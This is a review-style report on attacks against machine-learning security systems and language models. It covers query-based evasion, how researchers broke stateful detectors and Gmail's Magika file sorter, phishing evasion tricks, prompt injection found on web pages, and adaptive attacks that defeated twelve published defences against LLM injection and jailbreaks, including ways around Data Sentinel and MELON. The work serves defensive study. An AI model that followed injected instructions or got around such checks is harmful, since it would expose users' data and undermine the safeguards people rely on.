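Model extraction gives the attacker a closer substitute because he trains it on the target's answers. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) credits the method to Nicolas Papernot and co-authors and notes that it requires only labels, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it.

Papernot's team fooled classifiers hosted by Google, Amazon and MetaMind this way, but the tasks were easy. On Google's service, they had trained the classifier themselves on small datasets such as MNIST, and they counted any wrong answer as a success. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that earlier methods, including this one, would need millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier.

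An attacker who copies the model pays for the queries once and can then prepare as many inputs as he likes, whereas the other query attacks need new queries for each input. Suppose a usable copy takes 50,000 queries (an invented figure), which would cost $120 at Clarifai's fee. Fooling the model on 100 pictures by estimating gradients would take over a million queries and cost about $2,800. The copy is cheaper even if only some of the attacks transfer to the original model. Its queries also look less suspicious, because they can be a varied collection of ordinary pictures, while the other methods submit thousands of versions of the same one.

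### Query limits and bans

A limit on queries has to be very low to stop the best attacks on an undefended model, and few services could impose such a limit on honest customers. Half of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 finished within 11 queries, and the phishing detectors failed after 30.

Query limits are more useful when the model is already hard to fool. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on Mądry's digit reader, changing each pixel by no more than 0.3, the maximum it was designed to withstand. They allowed up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries for each picture, and the network still classified 88.25% of the pictures correctly. An attacker with a few hundred queries would do worse, so a company may get more protection from combining a hardened model with a moderate query limit than from either alone.

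Some theory supports limiting the number of queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, cite their earlier proof that an attacker with few queries has difficulty attacking classifiers whose decision boundaries are sufficiently unpredictable. They add that such results hold only for some artificial data distributions.

If a social media company removes an account for uploading a prohibited picture, a probe that the filter catches does the attacker much more harm than one that gets through. This is a problem for attacks that follow the decision boundary, because the filter catches around half of the probes near it. If half of the 8,600 probes in the earlier example were caught and the company banned an account after ten offences, the attacker would need about 430 accounts to disguise one picture. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Edoardo Debenedetti,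 Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr redesigned several attacks to reduce the number of queries that the filter would catch. The new versions made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer such queries, but often needed many more queries overall.

### Detecting series of similar queries

Gradient estimation and boundary attacks require long series of nearly identical queries, which ordinary users seldom send. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Steven Chen, Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector that looks for such series by keeping a record of each account's queries. It converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and measures how far a new query is from its nearest neighbours in the record. If the average distance is too small, the operator closes the account. The detector caught the attacks they tested, including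 a version of the gradient estimate by Ilyas and colleagues.

An attacker can spread queries over many accounts so that no single account's record contains enough of them to reveal the attack. Blacklight, a system that Huiying Li and co-authors published in 2022, compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts and refuses it if it is too similar to any of them. It reduced the success rate of standard query attacks to almost zero.

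The following year Ryan Feng and co-authors broke Blacklight and several related systems, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Their attacker first learns the system's rule by submitting pairs of pictures that differ by varying amounts and seeing which ones it refuses. Then he runs an ordinary attack with its probes spread just widely enough to be accepted, and adjusts the spread whenever he is refused again. Modifying six existing attacks in this way raised success rates against the defended models from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, within query budgets that the researchers considered reasonable.

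The attacker learned what he needed from the refusals. An operator could close accounts, so that the attacker loses one with each refusal, or keep answering while investigating, so that the rule isn't revealed. Either would make the adaptive attack harder, but a strict rule also flags honest users who upload a burst of photographs or successive frames of a video. No rule of this kind detects a transfer attack, which may need only one query.

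### Magika and Gmail

Nasr and colleagues studied an attack on Gmail's malware detection. Gmail can't run its most thorough scanners on every attachment, so it works in stages. A fast scan looks for known malware, then software identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a small neural network that Google had also released to the public, does part of this sorting. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

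The researchers, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, found that Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version of Magika. Gmail's servers were closed to outsiders, but an attacker could download Magika and compute its gradient on their own computer. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack repeatedly used the gradient to find the most influential of these bytes, tried new values for them, and kept the change that increased the loss most.

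Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time in a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, but many of the changed files would no longer have opened. The researchers then restricted the attack to bytes that a program ignores, such as comments in a PDF or names inside a ZIP archive, and tested it on seven common file types. This attack fooled Magika 90% of the time with 13 bytes, and 100% of the time when it could change more.

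These success rates are for Magika alone. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Gmail as a whole with one malicious PDF, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked. They chose a file that popular anti-virus programs didn't recognise, altered it to fool older file-type detectors as well as Magika, and removed the ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise appeared to send it straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. The missing extension makes the attack less practical, since some computers won't know how to open the file, although Ubuntu 22 did.

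Google's obvious remedy was to stop sharing the parameters. The researchers tested several ways of doing so, always assuming that the attacker knew the method and could train substitutes on similar data:

- Retraining the same network from a new random start cut the success rate with ten changed bytes from about 90% to 35%. An attacker who trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled them all recovered most of the loss.
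- Changing the architecture lowered the success rate further, but a varied collection of substitutes helped again.
- Reading bytes from secret positions in the file worked until the attacker trained enough substitutes, up to 4,096 of them, and success rose above 90%. He could save effort by submitting test files with shifted contents and working out the positions from the answers.
- Training the public network to have different gradients from the private one also failed against an attacker who trained more substitutes in the same way.

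The substitutes did much better here than in the experiments by Alecci and colleagues. The attacker knew the general design of the network and could gather 20 million files from much the same sources as Google, so few of his guesses were wrong.

Adversarial training helped against attacks that changed only a few bytes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training attacks did succeeded almost every time. Training against 15 changed bytes also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, which is too low for a service the size of Gmail.

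The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, on each block of 16 bytes. Full encryption uses many rounds, so changing one bit of the input alters the whole block unpredictably, and a network can't learn from the result. A single round leaves enough of a pattern for the network to learn the file types, but a substitute trained under another key learns different patterns. An attacker with 512 substitutes, each with its own key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

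That is a large improvement, though the byte counts overstate it. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes in the first 2,048 bytes, so a malware author can alter 50 as easily as 13. The researchers acknowledge that byte counts don't capture an attacker's real effort, and that changing enough bytes at random also causes errors. The lower success rate is a better measure of the benefit. But an attacker who prepares ten versions of a file, each with an independent 20% chance, has an 89% chance that at least one fools Magika. He would still need to get past the other checks, and he would have to send the versions through Gmail to find out which one worked.

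The designers of the defence tested it themselves. They gave their attacker full knowledge of the method, which is more than many earlier papers did, but they say that many queries to the private model could still defeat the defence. The record of other defences is a reason to wait for outsiders to try to break this one.

### Which systems can enforce a limit

Query limits work best when a company runs the service on its own computers and knows who its customers are. A bank, for example, can count how often one person applies for a loan. Attackers can still steal accounts or pay to use other people's, but each new account takes effort or money.

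Free services have less control. Anyone can open several email accounts and send attachments from one to another until something gets through. The provider can restrict new accounts and look for groups of accounts that behave alike, which slows the attacker but doesn't set a firm limit on attempts.

A company can't count queries to software on the attacker's own machine, such as the Cylance anti-virus program. It also can't count them for a car, whose owner can show its cameras as many altered signs as he can print. A phone that asks for a passcode after several failed face scans is a partial exception, because its hardware keeps the count even when a thief has the phone, as long as the thief can't tamper with it.

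Shipping a model to users often exposes its parameters, since a determined user can extract them from the program. The developer should then plan for an attacker with white-box access. The same applies to a company that runs a published model on its own servers, as Google did with Gmail. The company can limit queries to its servers, but an attacker can develop the attack on the published copy without sending any.

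### How far to rely on secrecy

The case for secrecy is that attackers have limited time and money. Hiding scores, parameters or preprocessing adds to their work, and an attacker who has to buy accounts or train hundreds of substitute models may turn to an easier victim. Nasr and colleagues take this view, and aim only to make Magika hard enough to fool that it is no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences.

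The argument against relying on a hidden model is the one behind Kerckhoffs's principle, that a defender can't tell how long a secret will last. In several of these experiments, attackers recovered the secrets by querying the system. They worked out which bytes the network read and how similar two queries could be, and they copied whole classifiers from their output labels. Google had published Gmail's parameters, so attackers didn't have to recover them.

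The key in Gmail's defence is a better kind of secret, since the attacker can know everything else about the method. It is harder to replace than a password, because the network is trained on files scrambled with one particular key, and a new key requires a newly trained network. Retraining is probably a modest expense for a model as small as Magika, but it could be a serious one for a large model. The researchers also doubt that the method would work on harder tasks. File types differ so much that a network can still recognise them after scrambling, but it might not recognise the objects in a scrambled photograph.

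Secrecy also keeps out people who would report weaknesses. Google had released Magika with a warning that it wasn't built to withstand attack and an invitation to send in adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues argue that the open release made both the attack and their study possible, and Google changed the production system as a result. The solution was to leave the original model public and keep a differently trained one private for Gmail, so that outsiders can study the design without obtaining a working copy of the defence.

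## What attackers have been seen to do

The researchers who got a malicious PDF past Gmail's filters computed gradients through a copy of Google's network. It is much less clear whether criminals ever do this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals mostly guess, using simple tricks that need no knowledge of machine learning. The team included staff from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and could draw on company records that university researchers rarely see.

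The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Two years earlier, the research company Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. A public database misses incidents that nobody noticed or reported, so the researchers also looked through a security company's logs.

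### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The company's detector uses several image classifiers to check whether a web page imitates a known brand, and gives each page a score. Clear scores lead to an automatic decision, and pages with doubtful scores go to human analysts. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and gave doubtful scores to 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest looked unlike the training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo.

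| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, stacked or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires a gradient. One page, for example, misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture.

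These pages are weaker evidence about gradients than they first appear. The detector was unsure about all of them, so each had only partly fooled it. A page that it confidently scored as harmless, which is what a skilled attacker would aim for, would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker arrived at it. When they presented the work in February 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

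Other evidence shows that simple tricks work. Ji et al. (2024) tested six detectors that judge pages by their appearance on more than 450,000 real phishing sites. The detectors performed worse than their developers' results suggested, and visible changes were especially effective against those that rely on logos. Egress, a company that sells email security, found that criminals pad their emails with random characters, line breaks and genuine links to companies such as Uber, so that filters that analyse language are less likely to flag them, CyberScoop reports. Some filters release a message if the scan takes too long, so enough padding can get it delivered without fooling the model.

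### Do people fall for the pages?

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person, and a blurred logo might give it away. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that a company's detector had been unsure about and let through, without telling them the study was about phishing. The best pages fooled nearly everyone, including people who worked in IT, while most participants recognised the clumsy ones. The researchers deliberately chose pages of both kinds, so the results don't show what share of such pages would succeed. They report that most of the pages the company gave them were poorly made.

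Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, added a comparison with ordinary phishing. They showed 470 people 15 screenshots each, seven of them of genuine pages. For half of the participants, the remaining eight showed ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues collected.

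People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing, so the criminals' tricks probably lost them some victims. Of the four laboratory alterations, only spelling mistakes made people noticeably more suspicious. The other three were adding a row of images at the bottom, making the typed password visible, and changing the background. A new background changes far more of the picture than a spelling mistake does, which is further evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to what people notice. Hao, Diwan and colleagues built an attack on logo detectors around the observation that people can overlook large changes to a logo.

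Yuan and colleagues told their participants to look for phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at home. The comparison with real evasive pages is also rough, because those pages covered only eight of the study's fifteen brands.

Phishing is therefore one of the few crimes in which attackers could benefit from making a less visible change. If they evaded the detector without making the page look odd, they would keep the victims that a blurred logo drives away. The laboratory results suggest that they could do this with a new background, without calculating tiny changes to pixels.

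### Two evasion competitions

Competitions show what skilled people do when they have access to a detector and a reason to beat it. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which nine participants received ten phishing pages and could query seven detectors as often as they liked. Each detector read a page's source code and returned a probability that the page was phishing. Participants had to get that probability below 0.1 without changing how the page looked in a browser. Each success earned a point, and the number of queries decided ties.

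Four teams scored the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Checking ten finished pages against seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winners used only 250 for everything else. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked. The contestant in last place made 110,222 queries and scored three points.

The third-placed contestant, Ryan Reeves, tested popular websites until he found one, Adobe's home page, that all seven detectors classified as harmless. He converted each phishing page into a long string of letters and digits, hid the string inside Adobe's code, and added a script that rebuilt the phishing page when someone opened it, so the detectors did not process the page a visitor would see. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, also hid their pages this way, but they mixed the string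 with Bible verses so that its distribution of characters looked more like ordinary writing.

The seven detectors that one trick beat were all versions of a single model, each ignoring extreme values in more of the features it measured than the last, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The scoring also discouraged automated attacks. Kaspersky's team said they had considered copying the model from its answers but gave up because the leader had used only 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing of this account, since a score of 608 had been public for weeks, but they agree that the leaderboard pushed teams to use fewer queries.

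Query counts also don't measure human work. Reeves, working alone, finished on the twelfth day. Kaspersky's two researchers submitted their final entry on the forty-second and last day. The fourth team made 9,982 queries but had probably automated them, so it may have put in the least effort of all. Outside the contest, a criminal with unlimited queries might prefer that approach.

The organisers' malware contest the year before had a similar result. In its first phase, teams built detectors that had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware and raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files. The best detector, which included a layer that looked for attackers sending repeated queries, stopped 77% of the malicious files that contestants submitted in the second phase. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their files past every detector by embedding each malicious program inside another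 program.

### How much access outsiders have

Some attacks in research papers would be impossible against many companies' systems, because outsiders can't reach the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build or run such systems what an outsider could see and do. About a third said outsiders could submit inputs and see the results, and a quarter said outsiders had no access. Another 7.4% said outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results. Only 4.1% described a system that would permit a white-box evasion attack.

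The respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could make. About 19% gave no answer.

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |

Of eleven black-box attacks in the research literature, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Respondents reported only the very highest range less often, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers study an uncommon case. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited, so the mismatch matters less than it seems. By the survey's figures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries could be run against about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 against about 29%. Attacks that need only a handful of queries would make a bigger difference, because they could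 be run against up to another 15.6%.

Research on poisoning is further from practice. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could reach their training data directly. But many of the others took some data from public sources, and Souly and colleagues have since shown that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. Almost half of respondents also fine-tuned models from other organisations, so an attacker could poison one of those models instead.

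The respondents volunteered through social media and professional groups, so they may not represent the industry. They answered in mid-2023, and the survey excluded people who said they only used services like ChatGPT. The answers therefore reveal little about today's language-model agents. They also describe what outsiders could do rather than what anyone has done.

Even a system that accepts unlimited inputs may give an attacker little to learn from. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam, which check for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before any model judges the content. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which check caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time. Since each post earns little, spammers have to send many of them, which makes their behaviour easier to detect than the content of the posts.

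Published experiments rarely cover what attackers have been seen to do. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusions. One fifth experimented on real systems. Three papers estimated the cost of an attack in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

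### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system, which watches an organisation's network traffic for signs of a break-in, is a particularly difficult target for gradient attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons: the attacker doesn't have the model, the system isn't built to answer outsiders' queries, and the measurements it uses depend on one another.

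The last of these is a mathematical obstacle. Suppose a detector records that a connection sent 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and 500 bytes per packet. An attacker using the gradient might calculate that the connection would look harmless with 10 packets, 4,000 bytes in total and 600 bytes per packet. No such connection can exist, because 4,000 bytes in 10 packets is 400 per packet. The attacker must find real traffic that produces the numbers he wants and still carries out the break-in. Much of the earlier research skipped this step and altered the numbers directly.

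An attack may also fail if the model changes while the attacker is still preparing it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring systems that keep learning from new traffic.

These obstacles rule out some attacks but not all. Apruzzese and colleagues praise an experiment in which Milad Nasr and co-authors altered live traffic without knowing which packets would come next, a much more realistic limit than most papers set. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that the practical threat is simple changes made without any knowledge of the model, since they take almost no effort. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring these systems too little benefit to justify their use.

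That conclusion is reasonable for a company with a limited budget, but the agreement between these papers adds less evidence than it seems. Both the 2023 and the 2026 paper cite work by Giovanni Apruzzese and co-authors for the observation that nobody has found a real attacker using gradients. Both rely on that team's unsuccessful search and include no search of their own.

### Demonstrations and crimes

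MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes both researchers' experiments and real crimes. Four of its cases appear earlier in this report, and sorting them by who was responsible gives a different impression of them.

| Target | Who did it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance anti-virus | Researchers | Added text from safe programs to malicious files |
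| Proofpoint email protection | Researchers | Trained a substitute model and used it to design messages |
| Face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Used stolen photographs and faked videos |
| VirusTotal threat intelligence | Unknown | Uploaded many altered samples of one ransomware family |

The attack on Proofpoint most resembles those in academic papers, and researchers carried it out. The tax office fraud relied on a convincing picture of the right person, so it is closer to forgery than to a search for the model's errors. The VirusTotal case is the hardest to interpret because the uploader's purpose is unknown.

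Another entry in the catalogue concerns a commercial phishing detector. *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, describes adversarial examples found in the detector's logs. They appear to be the same pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, so treating the paper and the catalogue entry as separate evidence would count one set of attacks twice.

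Researchers have also attacked Google Chrome's phishing detector. According to Draganovic and colleagues, one team cracked an earlier version in 2016. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) describes tests of its replacement, which uses an image classifier and is part of a system that reports millions of phishing attacks a week. A detector with so many users is an obvious target for criminals, but these tests show only what attackers could do, not whether criminals have done it.

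### Prompt injection on the web

Prompt injection needs no gradients and hardly any skill, since the attacker only has to write an instruction where a language model will read it. If criminals prefer easy attacks, this one should be common. Google's Threat Intelligence teams looked for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to thenote.app's *AI threats in the wild*, a summary of Google's report, the teams searched for known patterns, used the language model Gemini to classify the matches, and checked the results by hand to remove false alarms.

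Google studied prompt injection attacks against AI agents browsing the web and found pranks, attempts to influence search rankings, and some malicious instructions meant to steal data or destroy files. One type told an AI assistant to delete everything on its user's computer, but Google considered it unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the report as attributing most of the examples to individual website owners "running experiments or pranks", who did not use the advanced methods in recent research papers.

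The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Google expects attacks to keep growing in number and sophistication. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of cases, because a rise from 100 pages to 132 would mean much less than one from 100,000 to 132,000.

Forcepoint, a security company, carried out a separate investigation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists ways of hiding instructions that the investigations found, including shrinking the text to a single pixel, making its colour nearly transparent, and putting it in comments in a page's code that browsers don't display. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same wording on several unrelated sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

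Both investigations counted hostile text, not successful attacks. A malicious instruction does no harm unless an agent reads it, follows it, and has access to carry it out. Google's search may also have missed the most dangerous cases, because it looked for known patterns on public pages. An attacker who wants one company's data would do better to put the instruction in an email or a shared document, which a public web archive doesn't contain.

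### What goes unrecorded

Security teams mostly learn about the attacks that fail. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The collection contained only messages that recipients had recognised and reported, so it missed any that fooled both the filters and the reader.

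The company whose product failed may have little reason to investigate. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a ransom after malware gets past a detector. The customer bears the loss, and the contract usually protects the detector's developer. If neither examines how the file got through, they can't tell whether the attacker used gradients or made a lucky guess.

Large collections of logs also over-represent attackers who work in bulk. Apruzzese and colleagues think this explains a disagreement in July 2022 between Battista Biggio, a founder of the research field, and Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. Berlin was thinking of criminals who send the same kind of attack to thousands of targets, and bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them that way. Many research papers are about someone who attacks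 quietly and perhaps only once. A spy who needs access to one ministry, for example, would leave few traces in a month of phishing logs.

Attacks can also work without gradients. Square Attack finds errors by random search and can do better than a gradient attack. Nasr and colleagues expect that someone without gradients could attack Gmail's file sorter in much the same way as they did, by trying random changes and keeping the best. In the July 2022 exchange, Biggio similarly said that an automated search through realistic changes to a file could find blind spots even in a complicated system, although he considered l_p limits of little use there. A company that prepares only for blurred logos and padded emails would not be ready for such a search.

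Whether criminals start to use these methods depends largely on cost. Berlin argued that computing an adversarial example is already cheap, but that building software to produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace is expensive. If such software became cheaper to write, criminals would have much less reason to keep relying on guesswork.

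## Can defences for language models withstand attackers who adapt?

An automated search through pixels gets useful feedback at every step, because a small change in brightness usually causes a small change in the classifier's score. A search through words gets much less useful feedback, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence or leave it unchanged, and no word lies halfway between "send" and "delete". *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) gives this difficulty as one of several reasons why robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models.

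### Why the older definitions don't fit

Attacks on pictures are limited to small changes so that the right answer stays the same. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, however, needs it to refuse whatever the user types. There is no original text to stay close to, so the set A contains every text the model accepts. If the developer has published the model's parameters, an attacker can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

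Without a limit, it is also unclear what counts as an attack. A user can paste harmful instructions into a chatbot and ask it to repeat them. The reply is harmful, but the user learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues find no accepted standard for excluding such trivial cases.

It is also harder to judge whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but to decide whether a reply about explosives is harmful, someone has to know whether the instructions would work. Early studies searched the reply for certain phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge. Some of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge, so that a successful attack looks like a failure. And if a defence filters replies using a model similar to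 the judge, it blocks the replies that the judge would have counted as harmful, much as the output filter tested by Deep and colleagues blocked the text that their scoring looked for.

It is harder to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, too. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single test set covers everything people do with a chatbot. Companies also update their models without announcing it. If an attack that worked in March fails in June, an outsider can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has only blocked that one attack.

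### Who attacks and who is harmed

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and any harm usually falls on other people, such as the victims of a weapon built with the model's help. The victim of a prompt injection is the user, who may lose private data or money.

A model can deal with a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that finds a malicious instruction in an email has to ignore it and still use the rest of the email to do what the user asked. If the agent stops whenever something looks suspicious, it protects the user's data but lets anyone who can email the user interrupt its work.

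Prompt injection is easier to score, because the tester can check whether the agent took a forbidden action, such as sending an email. But building realistic tools and documents for the agent to use takes a lot of work. Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a chatbot should never give instructions for a bomb, whereas a classifier must still answer "cat" for some pictures. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own, so it is hard to define what the model must never say.

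### Weak attacks and flattering results

Attackers can adapt gradient methods to text, but the results are poor. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker can compute which way those numbers should move, but must then choose a real token that lies roughly in that direction. GCG, the best-known such method, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. It therefore takes 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token ending to the prompt, and that ending is usually gibberish. Rando and colleagues consider such methods close to random search and note that people still find better attacks by hand.

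A developer could run PGD or AutoAttack on an image classifier and get a reasonable first estimate of its robustness. Developers of defences for language models have no equally good tool. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that these developers mostly test against fixed lists of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with little computation and don't adjust it to the defence. The researchers consider this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier.

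### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a computer has optimised against jailbreaks.
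- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that screen text for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the attacks followed the same loop:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
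3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use them to update the method for proposing new ones, and repeat.

The researchers ran this loop with human attackers and three automated methods, choosing those they expected to work best against each defence. The first automated method used gradients. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and is trained to write more like those that score well. The third was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time. A second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass-or-fail result would not have shown which failures came close.

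The table shows results for seven of the defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. The search could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
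| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard protected Gemini best, but with it Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed attack on Gemini, so the search had little to overcome. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have thought the model safe, but the search succeeded in at least 47% of cases.

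The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. The search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% against the ordinary Llama model. Reinforcement learning produced harmful replies to 98% of test requests with RPO and to all of them with Circuit Breakers. It also beat StruQ in every case tested.

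Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as malicious if the model fails. The attack learned to redefine the user's task in a way that meant the model still passed this check. The model then did the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, they must have come from the untrusted text. On the Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about MELON, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. With a description of MELON, the search produced instructions that applied only to the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

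Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test. "Success" can mean getting the model to produce a harmful reply, a particular phrase or an unauthorised email. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also complain in *PIArena* that the field has no shared platform for testing defences against prompt injection. Small differences in the table mean little, because the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

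The researchers did not test CaMeL and similar designs, which separate instructions from data and were bound to defeat the attacks in most of the chosen cases. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but not against these designs.

### People against programs

For the human part of the study, more than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep experimenting after their first success. Between them, the participants succeeded at all 40 challenges.

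On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%, but this compares the results of many people combined with a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search might have closed the gap.

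Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks for one particular target, than like research on image models. They recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand. Automated attackers need supervision because they exploit flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, one learned that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which scored highly but did not test the defence. The researchers therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

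Coding assistants can now do some of the expert's work. The workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes using assistants such as Claude Code to read a defence's source code, find its hidden instructions and assumptions, and write attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence by up to 50–60%.

### Web pages that mislead agents

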